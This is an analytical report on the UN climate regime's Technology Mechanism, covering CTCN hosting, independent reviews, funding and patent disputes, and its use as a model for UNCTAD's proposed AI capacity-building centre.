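# The UNFCCC Technology Mechanism as a model for AI capacity-building institutions

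## What the Technology Mechanism is and who runs it

The Technology Mechanism is the part of the UN climate regime that helps developing countries obtain and use climate technology. Governments created it in 2010 under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which they hold the climate talks. It has a policy committee, the Technology Executive Committee (TEC), and a service body, the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN). People who design AI institutions study it because they face a similar problem. A few countries and companies hold most of the technology, and many other governments lack the equipment and skills to use it. In 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed a similar institution for AI.

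### The bargain behind it

In the climate talks, technology transfer covers know-how and the ability to use and adapt equipment, as well as the sale of equipment itself. In Article 4, paragraph 5 of the Convention, developed countries promised to take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" such transfer, and to support developing countries' own technologies and skills. Under paragraph 7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on how far developed countries deliver money and technology. Developing countries have therefore treated technology as something owed to them under a bargain rather than as aid.

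The treaty's promise on technology set no quantities or deadlines, and the words "as appropriate" let each government judge what it owed. The treaty also does not bind companies, which own much of the technology. For most of two decades, developing countries complained that little had come of the promise. In 2001 governments set up an expert group to study the subject and give advice, and in 2008 they added the Poznan strategic programme, which provided modest funding through the Global Environment Facility. The G-77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, wanted a standing technology body with its own fund.

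The Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting at which the UNFCCC's member states take decisions, established the Technology Mechanism at Cancún in December 2010. Its decision 1/CP.16 listed the functions of the mechanism's two parts. The same decision created the Green Climate Fund, but that fund has a separate board and pays for climate projects of every kind. The Technology Mechanism received no fund of its own.

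### The committee, the Centre and the Network

The TEC is a committee of experts elected by the COP to serve in a personal capacity. The Cancún decision gave it twenty seats, nine for developed countries and eleven for developing ones, with one of the eleven reserved for small island states and another for the least developed countries. Members analyze what technologies countries need and which policies and barriers affect how those technologies spread, and they recommend action to governments. The committee usually produces policy briefs and a yearly set of key messages for the COP.

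None of this is binding. *Bonn Climate Change Conference* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 negotiators agreed on a text noting that the committee's recommendations "may inform" governments, taking national circumstances into account. They had also argued over whether to "welcome" or only "note" the 2025 joint annual report of the TEC and the CTCN. They settled on "welcome" about seven months after the COP that should have dealt with the report.

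The CTCN works for individual countries. The Centre, a small secretariat under a director, receives requests and manages the responses. The Network is a large roster of research institutes, companies, public bodies and non-governmental organisations. The CTCN's terms of reference, which the climate secretariat reissued with UNFCCC's *Revised functions of the Climate Technology Centre*, allow the Centre to answer a request itself or pass it to a suitable Network member, but assign the "substantive work" to the members.

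The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) offers three services. The best known is technical assistance, which is expert work done at a country's request, such as a feasibility study, a draft policy or a pilot. The CTCN also provides information and training as part of what climate negotiators call capacity building, which means strengthening the skills, institutions and rules a country needs to choose, run and adapt a technology. Finally, it connects governments, companies, researchers and funders in the hope that they will work together.

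A request for assistance must go through the country's national designated entity, an office named by the government and often housed in a ministry. A city, university or firm that wants help must first persuade that office. The Centre then refines and ranks requests with the office, and consults the country before choosing an organisation from the Network. Sending requests through the office keeps governments in charge of what outsiders do on their territory. It also means the service works only as well as the office does. Many of these offices are short of staff and money, so governments included support for them in the Centre's functions in 2025.

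Control over the CTCN is split between its Advisory Board and its host, the organisation that houses the Centre. The CTCN is accountable to the COP through the Board, on which government representatives from developed and developing countries sit alongside observers from groups such as business and research organisations. The Board approves the programme of work, the criteria for ranking requests and the criteria for joining the Network, but it only endorses the director's appointment, the budget and the accounts. The host employs the staff, and the director answers to the host's governing body for the Centre's efficiency. The Board can object when a country waits too long for help, but the host controls the recruitment and purchasing rules that may cause the wait. Reviewers have blamed the host's procedures for delays.

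### What the Paris Agreement added

Article 10 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that sets the current temperature goals, made the existing Mechanism serve the Agreement instead of creating a new technology body, and added a "technology framework" to guide its work. It also put more weight on innovation, including research and access to technology at an early stage of development, whereas the Cancún decision had dealt largely with existing technology. As a result, the Mechanism now answers to both the COP and the parallel meeting of the Paris Agreement's members (the CMA), and both must approve most decisions about it.

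When they adopted the Agreement, governments decided to assess periodically whether the Mechanism gets enough support and whether that support works. The second assessment began in June 2026 and should end in November 2027. Its terms show how hard governments find it to measure results. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that negotiators removed references to how far the support had responded to developing countries' needs, and to how far the priorities those countries identified had moved towards implementation. The climate secretariat will still consider what the priorities are, but the explicit measure that remains is whether funding has matched the Mechanism's budget and plans.

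### What it has no power to do

The Mechanism cannot compel a government or a company to transfer anything. It does not buy licences to patented technology or finance deployment, the stage at which a country installs a technology at scale. Its listed functions are to "advise", "support", "facilitate" and "encourage". The revised list of 2025 goes further than the old one, but it still limits the Centre's role in finance to helping countries prepare project proposals and "matchmaking" between them and possible funders.

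The CTCN can help a country with a study, a plan or a pilot, but money for deployment has to come from elsewhere, starting with the treaty's separate Financial Mechanism, which the Green Climate Fund and the Global Environment Facility operate. No funder is obliged to follow up on the CTCN's work. The CTCN's own budget depends on voluntary contributions. Governments have also never settled their dispute over patents.

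### Who hosts the Centre

The terms of reference place the Centre "within an existing institution", with a small core team. Governments avoided founding another UN agency, but this made the choice of host unusually important, because the host employs the staff, runs procurement and raises the money. When prospective hosts asked about fundraising in 2026, the UNFCCC replied on its question-and-answer page, *Host of the Climate Technology Centre*, that the Centre "is not part of the UNFCCC budget" and that the host is responsible for raising funds for the CTCN. Hosts did not have to contribute a minimum amount from their own funds.

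The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted the Centre from the start. In 2012 it bid on behalf of a consortium of partner institutions, and governments ranked its bid first, as UNFCCC's *Report on the discussions on key elements of the potential host agreement* (2012) records. The Centre began work in 2013, with UNEP and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) as co-hosts. UNIDO later left, and UNEP continued as the sole host.

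The Centre's original mandate ran only to 2026. At COP 30 in Belém in November 2025, governments extended it to the end of 2041 through the decision *Review of the functions of the Climate Technology Centre* (UNFCCC, 2025). The host's agreement runs for five years, and the COP may renew it twice, for five years each time, if independent reviews find that the host is doing its job. Governments will not reconsider the Centre's own term and functions until 2039.

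They also rewrote the functions, with effect from 2027. Much of the Cancún list survives, and the additions read like a catalogue of complaints about the first decade. The Centre is to:

- help countries build their own systems of innovation, including Indigenous and locally developed technologies;
- give technical and logistical support to the national designated entities;
- help prepare project proposals that can attract finance, and look for funders;
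- answer requests through programmes and multi-country projects as well as one at a time;
- evaluate the long-term effects of its assistance, together with the national offices.

This is much more work, and the decision provides no budget for it. Its only language on funding "highlights the importance" of support to the Centre.

The COP also opened the hosting role to competition. The climate secretariat issued a call on 16 January 2026 and had received 22 proposals by the deadline two months later. The bidders included UN agencies, universities, a national Red Cross society and several small foundations. Only six proposals contained all the required information. UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026) describes how a panel of ten, six from the CTCN's Advisory Board and four from the TEC, then judged those proposals against 19 criteria. Each member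 marked each criterion as met or not met, based solely on what the bidders had written, and all criteria counted equally. To reach the shortlist, a bid needed at least 80 per cent of the marks in each of four categories: governance and management, technical capabilities, financial management, and the plan for running the CTCN.

Two of the six bids met the required standard in all four categories. UNEP submitted one, which received full marks in two categories. UNIDO, the former co-host, submitted the other with the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which specialises in procurement and project management. The African Centre for Technology Studies fell short only on governance and management. The remaining three bids, two from India and one from Egypt, fell short in all four categories.

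UNEP could cite its record of responding to more than 450 requests and assisting 115 countries, according to the panel's report. The report also showed that the CTCN had about 130 pieces of technical assistance under way and was completing about 30 a year, a pace at which the existing work would take more than four years. UNIDO and UNOPS proposed changing the service by adding ready-made packages for common requests, an online system for managing requests, and a quick advisory track for urgent needs. The panel gave them credit for this but found little evidence that they had achieved such speed "in a context comparable with hosting the CTCN". Any challenger would find that test hard to meet, because hardly any organisation has run anything comparable. The exercise was a fair check that the host was competent, but it was less suited to finding out whether a different host would do better,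 because the panel compared documents and not performance.

The decision then went to the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, the standing negotiating body that prepares many of the COP's decisions, at its session in Bonn in June 2026. Most governments, including the G-77 and China, wanted UNEP as host. The G-77 and China also asked that UNEP seek a partnership with the losing consortium, and UNIDO and UNOPS wanted the hosting agreement to mention such a partnership. Others worried that this would make it unclear who was accountable for what. The Arab Group had no substantive objection, but it held up the matter late in the session because it thought negotiators had treated its proposals on other technology items unfairly. Negotiators settled all the technology items as a package at an informal meeting on the evening of 17 June. The resulting conclusions, in UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate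 Technology Centre* (2026), recommend UNEP and encourage it to work with UNIDO, UNOPS and others "as appropriate".

Negotiators had not agreed on who should pay, and the UNFCCC's draft decision for COP 31, also titled *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), still had two versions of the paragraph on funding. One invited contributions from countries "in a position to do so", while the other called on developed countries to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" resources.

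COP 31, held in Antalya in November 2026, finalised the choice of the Centre's host. The conference ended two days late and without its main political declaration, but governments adopted seven decisions on technology. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a report for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, calls the decision on the host the most significant of the seven.

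## How a country's request is handled, and what three reviews found

UNEP's main task as host is to get expert help to countries that ask for it. Each request goes through the same stages: drafting, ranking, planning, tendering, delivery and follow-up.

### From request to finished project

Local organisations seldom approach their national designated entity. In a survey in early 2026, most of the entities that answered the question reported one or two approaches a year, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026). The entity drafts the request on a standard form, with help from CTCN staff, and must show how the request fits national plans, including the country's pledge under the Paris Agreement. One entity told the reviewers that governments with a clear idea of their needs can still struggle to turn it into a proper request.

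The Centre then checks whether the request is eligible and ranks it. Requests are rarely ineligible, and UNFCCC's *Report on the second independent review of the effective implementation* (2021) notes that the Centre found every request eligible during the period reviewed. Ranking is a greater obstacle. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the independent review of the effective implementation* (2017), by March 2017 the Centre had not selected 31 eligible requests, either because money was short or because the country had already asked for a lot. Since 2023 the CTCN has also concentrated on five areas: energy, transport, buildings and infrastructure, industry, and the links between water, energy and food. Several interviewees objected that some countries' needs fall outside all five.

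If a request ranks high enough, the Centre draws up a plan for the work and invites Network members to bid for it. In its early years, the Centre gave most projects without a tender to the partner institutions that had joined UNEP's bid to host it. This saved time but left the wider Network with little to do. Members had contributed to only 20 per cent of projects by the end of 2016, but they carried out about 75 per cent of new ones in 2020 and have kept roughly that share since. The Centre is supposed to consult the country before choosing an organisation, but some national offices complained that they had no influence over the choice.

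The winning organisation then does the work. Interviewees put the typical budget at about $150,000 or less, which leaves little for fieldwork or long consultations. No reliable figure exists for how long a project takes, but one interviewee said that six months of work "ends up taking two years". At the end of 2025 the CTCN had 17 requests under review, 54 in design and 62 in implementation, so work had yet to begin on more than half of the open requests.

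Until recently, the CTCN's involvement in a project ended with the final report. In 2025 it began offering further help on finished projects to national offices that asked for it, and it tested a form for recording the projects' outcomes. It also introduced support for offices that want to bring local organisations together or monitor a completed project. By the end of the year it had received three requests for this support.

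### Three reviews by one firm

The consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) carried out all three independent reviews under contract to the climate secretariat, so they are easier to compare but are not three separate opinions. Each review combined documents, interviews and a survey, but the mix of people consulted changed. For the 2017 review, EY interviewed 36 people, including staff of national offices, Network members and beneficiaries (the local organisations that receive the help). For the 2021 review, it interviewed 19, all from the CTCN's staff, Board, donors or partner institutions.

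The third review covers 2021 to 2025. The consultants read CTCN and UN documents, held 22 detailed interviews and ran a three-week survey. Only four of the 22 interviewees spoke for national offices, and all four had volunteered when they answered the survey. The others came from the CTCN and its Board, the TEC, UN agencies, climate funds, development banks and donors. The consultants interviewed no one as a Network member or beneficiary.

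The survey included these two groups, but few of them replied. Excluding bounced emails, 34 per cent of contacts at national offices responded (64 people), as did 18 per cent of those at Network members (239) and 29 per cent of beneficiaries (25). Of these, 57, 186 and 22 respectively finished the survey. Three in ten emails to Network members bounced, which suggests that a good part of the Network has lost touch with the Centre.

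### Results against targets

The CTCN began with very large targets. Its first programme of work set a target of 550 to 780 responses to requests over five years. By April 2017, well into the fourth year, it had received 181 requests and completed 13. It was even further from its targets for the results of that help. The CTCN was supposed to generate $0.6 billion of investment in climate technology by 2017. UNFCCC reported that, at the end of 2016, investors had committed $5,000 and another $1.14 million was under negotiation or being considered by possible funders. The CTCN had also helped to produce seven national or sectoral technology plans, against a target of 50 to 75.

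The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the target date was still a year away and investment tends to come several years after a study. The consultants thought the targets were too ambitious. They also found that most users were satisfied and that the process, though slow, was faster than at other international organisations.

In later years the CTCN met most of its targets, partly because it had lowered them. It planned 50 to 70 response plans for 2017 but only 30 to 40 for 2019. In the 2021 review, the consultants noted that the CTCN mostly based its objectives on past results and its budget, not on what it could improve. The third review's figures should be read with this in mind.

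| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 147 in 2021–2025 | 30 a year |
| Policies, plans, laws and similar documents supported | 22 (2023), 21 (2024), 68 (2025) | 10 a year |
| Attendance at training | 889 (2021), 3,067 (2025) | 1,000–1,500 a year |
| Countries with stronger national systems of innovation | 9 (2024), 15 (2025) | 4–5 a year |
| Partnerships | 6 (2022), 6 (2023), 5 (2025) | 5–10 a year |

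The number of completed projects is the most reliable of these figures. It averages just over 29 a year, with a peak of 46 in 2022. The count of policies and plans is harder to interpret. The CTCN reported 33 in 2021 and 34 in 2022, before it changed its definitions, so the jump to 68 is smaller than the last three years alone suggest. The count also combines laws with plans, and it does not show how many of them governments later applied. The attendance figures may count the same person more than once. The 2017 reviewers noted that the CTCN recorded participants at each event rather than individuals.

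The 33 national offices that responded gave technical assistance an average score of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, as did the 16 beneficiaries. Only 17 offices answered the questions about help they had received, so some of the 33 were probably rating a service they had not used in those years.

The CTCN has hardly tried multi-country projects, so there is even less evidence on them. Only two of the 147 completed projects involved more than one country, and countries made only two requests for such projects between 2021 and 2024. The approach may well save money where neighbours share a problem. In the third review, five of the eight national offices that answered the question (reported as 63 per cent) thought it more effective than working with one country at a time. One drawback they described was that the slowest country sets the pace for the rest. Governments have nonetheless written multi-country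 projects into the Centre's functions from 2027.

### What goes wrong

Delay is the most common complaint in the third review. Several interviewees said that procurement had taken longer than the project itself, and in some cases the wait exceeded a year. By the time the experts arrived, the minister or the ministry's priorities might have changed, and the help was no longer of much use. Most national offices had called the assistance timely in an earlier UN survey. But when the consultants compared their own surveys from the second and third reviews, they concluded that timeliness had got worse.

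EY criticised the CTCN's efficiency more bluntly in April 2026 than in August. In its April slides for the Advisory Board, *Third independent review of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN)* (2026), EY concluded that the CTCN had been "only partially efficient" and blamed, among other things, "slow UNEP administrative and procurement processes". The main text of the final report omits "only partially efficient" but still lists the host's complex procedures among the causes of delay. Both documents describe efficiency as "gradually improving". The CTCN and UNEP were due to comment on the draft in July, but neither document explains the change.

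It is also unclear whether the Centre worked faster with one host or two. Interviewees said UNEP's procedures for allocating funds and approving projects became slower after it took over full management in 2023. But in one recommendation, the consultants attribute procedural problems to the earlier arrangement with UNIDO. The Centre lost some of UNIDO's technical specialists in the change, and it also had high staff turnover and long periods under interim directors.

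Some national offices sit in a powerful ministry, while others consist of one person with little authority or money. One interviewee called this "the difference between having a champion and having a mailbox". If the person responsible leaves halfway through a project, much of the work of bringing ministries together may have to start again. Most offices told the consultants that they understood their role but lacked the means to carry it out.

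The Network has grown from about 600 members in 2020 to 929 in mid-2025, but 38 per cent of the members surveyed had never contributed to any of the CTCN's main services. Some had never found a tender that suited their expertise or region. Others complained of long waits and little explanation when they lost, and some organisations reportedly won a tender and were never told. The CTCN's efforts to introduce technology suppliers, governments and funders to one another have also produced little. It counted 23 "matchmaking opportunities" at one event in 2024, but interviewees said such contacts typically went no further than a first introduction.

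Most of these problems are old. Five of them appear in all three reviews, although the details change.

| Problem | 2017 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow projects | Too many decision-makers and too few staff | Delays and lack of transparency in choosing implementers | Procurement sometimes longer than the project |
| Weak national offices | Short of resources, high turnover | Half of those in developing countries short of resources | Most short of money and materials |
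| Underused Network | Most members inactive | More members doing projects, but few links between them | 38 per cent of surveyed members had never contributed |
| Too few staff at the Centre | Seven core staff, with posts left vacant | Fewer than ten full-time staff | Frequent shortages and high turnover |
| Little knowledge of long-term effects | No suitable monitoring system | New system, with too little data to judge | Follow-up form tested only in 2025 |

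The Network has improved the most, since its members now do most of the work that partner institutions once did. The weakness of national offices has been harder to fix. The CTCN has trained their staff at regional forums every year, but it cannot make a government give the office a budget or keep the same person in the job.

The hosts' own evaluations offer a partial cross-check. In 2024 UNEP published an evaluation, covering 2013 to 2022, of the programme under which it and UNIDO had hosted the Centre. The third review cites it to support the finding that Network members' involvement was uneven across regions and sectors. An earlier evaluation by the two hosts, from 2022, is among the sources for the finding that procurement delayed projects. The hosts had little reason to exaggerate faults in their own procedures, so their evaluations lend the criticism some weight. But EY's consultants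 drew on these evaluations for their own conclusions, so they are not fully separate evidence.

### Whether the help made a difference

Few of the CTCN's figures show whether a country ended up using more climate technology. In 2017 the consultants found that its monitoring system was not designed to capture such effects. The CTCN launched a new system in 2020, but by the time of the 2021 review it had impact data for only 24 projects, and these were forecasts of emissions reductions, people who would benefit and funding that would follow. The CTCN also did not write a completion report on its first programme of work, so there was no formal analysis of how far it had met the original targets.

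The 2021 reviewers recommended setting aside money to check on projects after they ended. The CTCN presented a form for this purpose to its Board in April 2024 and piloted it in 2025, but such checks are still rare. Interviewees for the third review blamed the shortage of staff, who put new requests before old ones. One added that every project has its own indicators, which makes results hard to compare even when someone collects them.

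Most of the evidence for lasting effects is therefore opinion. In the survey for the second review, 81 per cent of national offices and 77 per cent of beneficiaries thought that the CTCN's services had lasting effects. These respondents know the projects well, but they had also asked for the help and received it free. Opinions also differ on what would have happened without the CTCN. Stakeholders told the 2021 reviewers that other funders could have paid for its projects, although the CTCN got them started sooner. Five years later, an interviewee said that no one else would do the CTCN's early-stage work.

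One way to find out would be to compare countries the Centre helped with countries whose eligible requests it passed over, such as the 31 from the first few years. The two groups would differ, since the Centre ranked one above the other, but the comparison would show more than another satisfaction survey. None of the three reviews was designed to make this comparison.

EY's first recommendation in 2026 was for the CTCN to make such evaluation a permanent, adequately funded service and return to projects several years after they end. Governments had already added the evaluation of long-term effects to the Centre's functions from 2027. Without a larger budget, this work will compete with new requests for the same few staff. EY accepts a similar trade-off elsewhere, advising the CTCN to tailor its help and follow-up more closely to each country even if it can then take on fewer projects.

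## Why money and intellectual property limit what is transferred

The CTCN receives nothing from the UNFCCC's own budget. It operates on about $10 million a year, most of it from a few governments that are free to stop paying. The money pays for advice, but not for equipment or patent licences.

### Who pays for the CTCN

The CTCN has secured $134.9 million in payments and signed pledges since it began, according to its *Interim Financial Report and Briefing* (2026). Voluntary contributions account for $103.2 million and the climate treaty's funds for $29.6 million. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) last contributed in 2022 and the Green Climate Fund (GCF) in 2023. In 2025 the CTCN received money from eight governments and the Adaptation Fund, a smaller fund that helps countries cope with the effects of warming. CTCN's *Financial Overview* (2026) shows that Denmark paid $3.7 million of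 that year's $9.8 million.

Income varies a great deal from year to year, as the figures in the third review from UNFCCC show.

| Year | Cash received | Funds available at year end | Share without donor restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12.4 million | $23.1 million | 15% |
| 2021 | $12.1 million | $24.5 million | 16% |
| 2022 | $14.2 million | $27.5 million | 32% |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $20.4 million | 47% |
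| 2024 | $4.7 million | $32.5 million | 44% |
| 2025 | $9.8 million | $21.3 million | 51% |

The CTCN's cash income fell by two thirds between 2022 and 2024. Its year-end balances look healthier, but they probably include pledges that donors have signed but not yet paid. The CTCN's own accounts show a balance of $12.5 million at the end of 2025, not $21.3 million.

The CTCN's budget shortfall is small because it plans around the money it has. UN rules do not let it carry out activities beyond the resources in its trust fund. It received $9.8 million in 2025 against a budget of $10 million, and for 2027 it expects $11.5 million against a proposed $11.9 million. CTCN's *Annual Operating Plan and Budget for 2026* (2025) sets out two versions of the 2026 plan, which the secretariat drew up after the Advisory Board asked for more ambition. One cost $10.8 million and continued business as usual,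 while the other cost $15.8 million and added more forums for national offices and more work on projects after they end. The Board approved $11.1 million. The $5 million difference between the two versions is a better guide to what the CTCN lacks than the official shortfall.

Donors also restrict what the CTCN can do with their money. Of the funds it expects for 2027, 49 per cent come from the Adaptation Fund and must go to that fund's programmes. Another $5.2 million is unrestricted, but running the Centre will take $2.3 million of it. That leaves about $3 million for activities that are expected to cost $5.3 million. A year earlier, the CTCN had forecast a shortfall of only $0.9 million in unrestricted money for 2027.

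These restrictions weaken the principle that countries decide what help they get. The Adaptation Fund was to pay for 19 of the 30 new projects planned for 2026. A country that wanted help cutting emissions had to compete for the other 11.

The competition to host the Centre made fundraising harder. In April 2026 the secretariat warned that new pledges would be difficult to secure until governments had announced the hosting arrangement (CTCN, *Resource Mobilization and Partnership*, 2026). By the end of July the CTCN had received $6.9 million, mostly from earlier pledges. Less than $0.5 million was new money, from Japan and Spain. Companies and foundations have not filled the gap, and interviewees for the third review partly blamed UNEP's administrative and financial rules.

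More money would not solve everything, because the CTCN does not spend all it has. It spent $8.2 million in 2025, about 80 per cent of its approved budget (CTCN, 2026), and expects to spend 87 per cent in 2026. Slow procurement and vacant posts delay work that already has funding, although unpredictable income also makes it harder to keep staff.

The CTCN's funds are tiny compared with the cost of putting technology to use. Its Board recently raised the spending limit per request from $250,000 to $300,000. In March 2026 the GCF approved a $43.6 million project with Kenya Commercial Bank to spread climate technology among small businesses and farmers in Kenya. That is more than the CTCN receives in four years. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), the GCF approved 50 proposals worth $3.25 billion in 2025. This was over 300 times the CTCN's income that year.

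### The gap between advice and investment

Governments expected the CTCN's studies and pilots to attract investment on this scale from the GCF, the GEF and others. But a country that has finished a CTCN study has to start again with different officials. Its national designated entity dealt with the CTCN, while the GCF works through a national designated authority and the GEF through its own focal point. These offices may sit in different ministries, and the third review found that they do not work together enough. The GCF also pays out money only through organisations it has accredited, so the country needs one of them to turn the study into a proposal. By then the fund's priorities may have changed, and the consultants found that such changes made the results of CTCN assistance hard to fit to GCF and GEF criteria.

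Changes in the funds' rules can also delay planning. Many countries choose their priorities through a technology needs assessment, a study of which technologies would help them most, and the GCF has paid for some of these. The number of assessments completed with GCF money fell from 11 in 2022 to one in 2025. The third review attributes this partly to a change of strategy at UNEP and partly to a new GCF rule that a country must submit a national strategy before it can receive this kind of funding.

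Governments have repeatedly asked the CTCN to work more closely with the GCF, and contact has increased. The CTCN held 11 joint events with the funds and other financial institutions in 2025, up from three in 2023. In a table drawn from its annual reports, the maturity of its "finance pipeline" rises from "limited" in 2021 to "very strong" in 2025. Yet the consultants found that few larger projects had received funding as a result. The CTCN also advertises $1.24 billion in "anticipated" funding from ten years of work on a budget of just over $100 million, but this figure is a forecast, and the CTCN has no reliable record of how much of the money arrived.

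Between 2015 and 2021, UNIDO ran ten CTCN projects with a $1.74 million grant from the GEF, choosing mature technologies that needed only moderate investment to spread. Haque (2022), in *Terminal Evaluation Validation form*, checked UNIDO's evaluation of the projects for the GEF's independent evaluation office. The evaluators had traced €0.33 million of investment in Mali and about €1.8 million in a biomass project in Sierra Leone. Together these come to a little more than the grant, whereas the CTCN's own forecast implies a return of about twelve to one. The emissions cuts they could trace in The Gambia and Sierra Leone were a few hundred tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in each country.

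The true figures may be higher, because nobody systematically followed up the projects, and several aimed at better policy rather than investment. But GEF money did not bring the CTCN much closer to other investors. The project attracted two international financial institutions to the Network, against a target of four, and took 63 months instead of 36. The evaluators recommended a second round of funding for the most promising 20 to 30 per cent of projects.

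Another approach was to put technology advisers inside development banks, where they would have lenders as colleagues. The GEF paid for regional technology centres at these banks under the Poznan strategic programme. According to the third review, the partnerships between the CTCN and the banks led to "limited cooperation". That finding is about work with the CTCN, and the centres may have done better at getting projects financed on their own.

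The Kenyan project is the clearest success. The CTCN signed an agreement with Kenya Commercial Bank, and the GCF approved the full proposal about six months after receiving it in September 2025. Because a lender with its own customers was involved before the application, the CTCN did not have to find an investor for a finished study. The consultants also point to GEF-funded projects in Tanzania and Uganda that grew out of technology needs assessments. But such cases are still rare. In April 2026 the CTCN reported talks with seven other banks and development institutions about expanding its projects, but none had yet led to an approved investment.

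The CTCN has had more regular success with the Adaptation Fund Climate Innovation Accelerator, which it runs with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Between 2020 and 2025 the accelerator supported 25 pilots in 23 countries and, by helping innovators apply to the Adaptation Fund, "unlocked" $17 million to expand adaptation work. That is about $700,000 per pilot, which is modest but more than twice the most the CTCN can spend on a request. CTCN's *Resource Mobilization and Partnership* (2025) records that in one case the fund approved a $5 million outline proposal for Burundi. A second phase runs until 2029 and will support up to 60 more projects.

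The accelerator probably does better because one fund pays for the pilot and can also pay for what comes next, so an innovator does not have to satisfy a new funder with different criteria. However, the $17 million measures access to money, not technology in use, and the third review drew partly on an impact report by UNDP, which helps run the programme.

### The dispute over patents

Even a country that has found an investor cannot get some technologies, because a company owns the rights and will not license them at an acceptable price. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the countries that granted the patent, usually for twenty years. Governments argued about patents throughout the negotiations that led to the Technology Mechanism, but the Cancún decision does not mention them.

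Developing countries' proposed remedies include compulsory licences, patent pools and an international fund to buy licences. Under a compulsory licence, a government allows a local company to use a patent without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. World Trade Organization rules permit this under certain conditions, but governments that try it risk a trade dispute. In a patent pool, owners agree to license a group of patents together on standard terms. An international fund would have a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, whose fund may cover the cost of patents and royalties.

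Developed countries reply that companies would invest less in research if governments could override their patents. They also argue that a lack of skilled people, reliable institutions and customers does more than patents do to keep technology out of poor countries.

The ozone treaty also provides one of the best-known examples supporting the developing countries' side. In the 1990s, Indian companies wanted to make HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not damage the ozone layer. According to Jayashree Watal, a former Indian trade negotiator, one owner of the technology quoted a price of $25 million, which the Indian side thought far too high. The alternatives were giving the owner a majority stake in a joint venture or accepting limits on exports. Ownership of clean energy technology is also concentrated. In 2010, UNEP, the European Patent Office and the research centre ICTSD found that six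 countries accounted for almost 80 per cent of patent applications in the field. Most of the organisations they surveyed had not licensed anything to a developing country in the previous three years.

The same survey also supports the developed countries' position. About 70 per cent of respondents were willing to offer easier terms to poor countries, and they gave slightly more weight to scientific skills and market conditions than to patent protection when deciding whether to license. In 2007 the legal scholar John Barton studied solar power, wind power and biofuels and found that patents were seldom a serious barrier. Buyers could choose among rival technologies, which kept royalties down, and Chinese and Indian companies had entered the solar and wind industries. Companies do not file patents in many of the poorest countries, so anyone there may legally use their inventions.

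Both sides can be right, because they often mean different technologies and different users. A country that imports solar panels can choose among many suppliers, and patents add little to the price. A company that wants to manufacture a product whose patents belong to two or three competitors may find that none of them will sell it a licence. So patents probably matter most to would-be manufacturers in the larger developing countries, while skills and money matter more to the poorest countries. Even a free licence may not be enough, because a patent rarely contains all the practical knowledge needed to run a factory, and a compulsory licence does not require the owner to teach it.

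The CTCN's projects show little about how often patents obstruct technology transfer, because a manufacturer that cannot get a licence has little reason to ask the CTCN for help. The projects often run into weak national offices and a lack of finance, but for the same reason this does little to support the developed countries' position. EY planned to look at intellectual property as part of the background to its third review, but the main text of the final report has no finding on the subject. The CTCN works with WIPO GREEN, a UN-run marketplace for green technology, though owners choose whether to offer anything there.

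### What the Technology Implementation Programme settled

At COP 28 in 2023, governments created the Technology Implementation Programme to help developing countries act on the technology priorities they had identified. It was meant to address three problems that an earlier assessment of the Mechanism had found, none of which concerned patents: limited resources, too little follow-up after CTCN projects, and inadequate support for national offices.

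Governments then spent two years arguing over what the programme should do. An October 2025 discussion paper by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a US think tank, set out the options. Some governments wanted to limit the programme to existing priorities, while broader proposals included a "global technology pool" covering every sector of the economy. Governments also disagreed over whether the programme should be permanent or last three to five years, whether the Technology Mechanism or the treaty's negotiating bodies should run it, whether it should have dedicated funding or rely on existing funds, and whether developing countries should contribute. Intellectual property appeared only as a possible topic for a global dialogue, alongside trade barriers and finance.

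Governments agreed at COP 30 the following month that the programme would go ahead. They neither created a fund to buy licences nor required patent owners to share their technology. The programme's original mandate names the GCF and the GEF among its sources of support. A country that wants to install a technology must therefore still apply to those funds and meet their criteria.

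## Proposals to build a similar institution for AI

The main proposal to copy the CTCN for AI comes from UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, which recommends "an AI-focused centre and network" to help developing countries adopt, adapt and develop AI. The report calls the CTCN "a useful model and reference point" but does not discuss how well it has worked.

### UNCTAD's centre and network

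UNCTAD describes the proposed centre in a few paragraphs of a chapter on international cooperation. The centre would provide technical assistance, build skills and help knowledge and technology reach developing countries. Free software and open data are of little use to a country without people who can program, use statistics and understand the field where AI will be applied, such as farming or health. Most people with these skills work for technology companies or live in developed countries. The help would also have to fit local needs, because many countries can absorb only a limited amount of new technology at a time.

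UNCTAD's proposal omits most of the details that would determine whether such a centre worked. It does not specify a host, a budget, who could request help, who would choose between requests, or who would pay for the next step after a study. The CTCN has had trouble with all of these, and its first two independent reviews were already public when UNCTAD wrote the proposal.

UNCTAD suggests building on two existing bodies: an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD. The Global Partnership is an awkward choice because UNCTAD complains in the same chapter that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in any of seven leading AI governance initiatives, including this one.

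An AI centre would also lack the CTCN's legal basis, the climate treaty's commitment on technology transfer, which developing countries can cite when funding falls short. UNCTAD relies instead on a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building and on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that encourages partnerships on the subject, but neither obliges anyone to provide funding.

For compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, UNCTAD's model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that operates the Large Hadron Collider. Few countries can afford advanced chips and large data centres alone, so they would share a facility as physicists share the collider. The CTCN would be a poor model for this because it has no machines to share. In one respect, computing is easier to share than a collider, because the machines can be in several countries and work together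 over fast networks.

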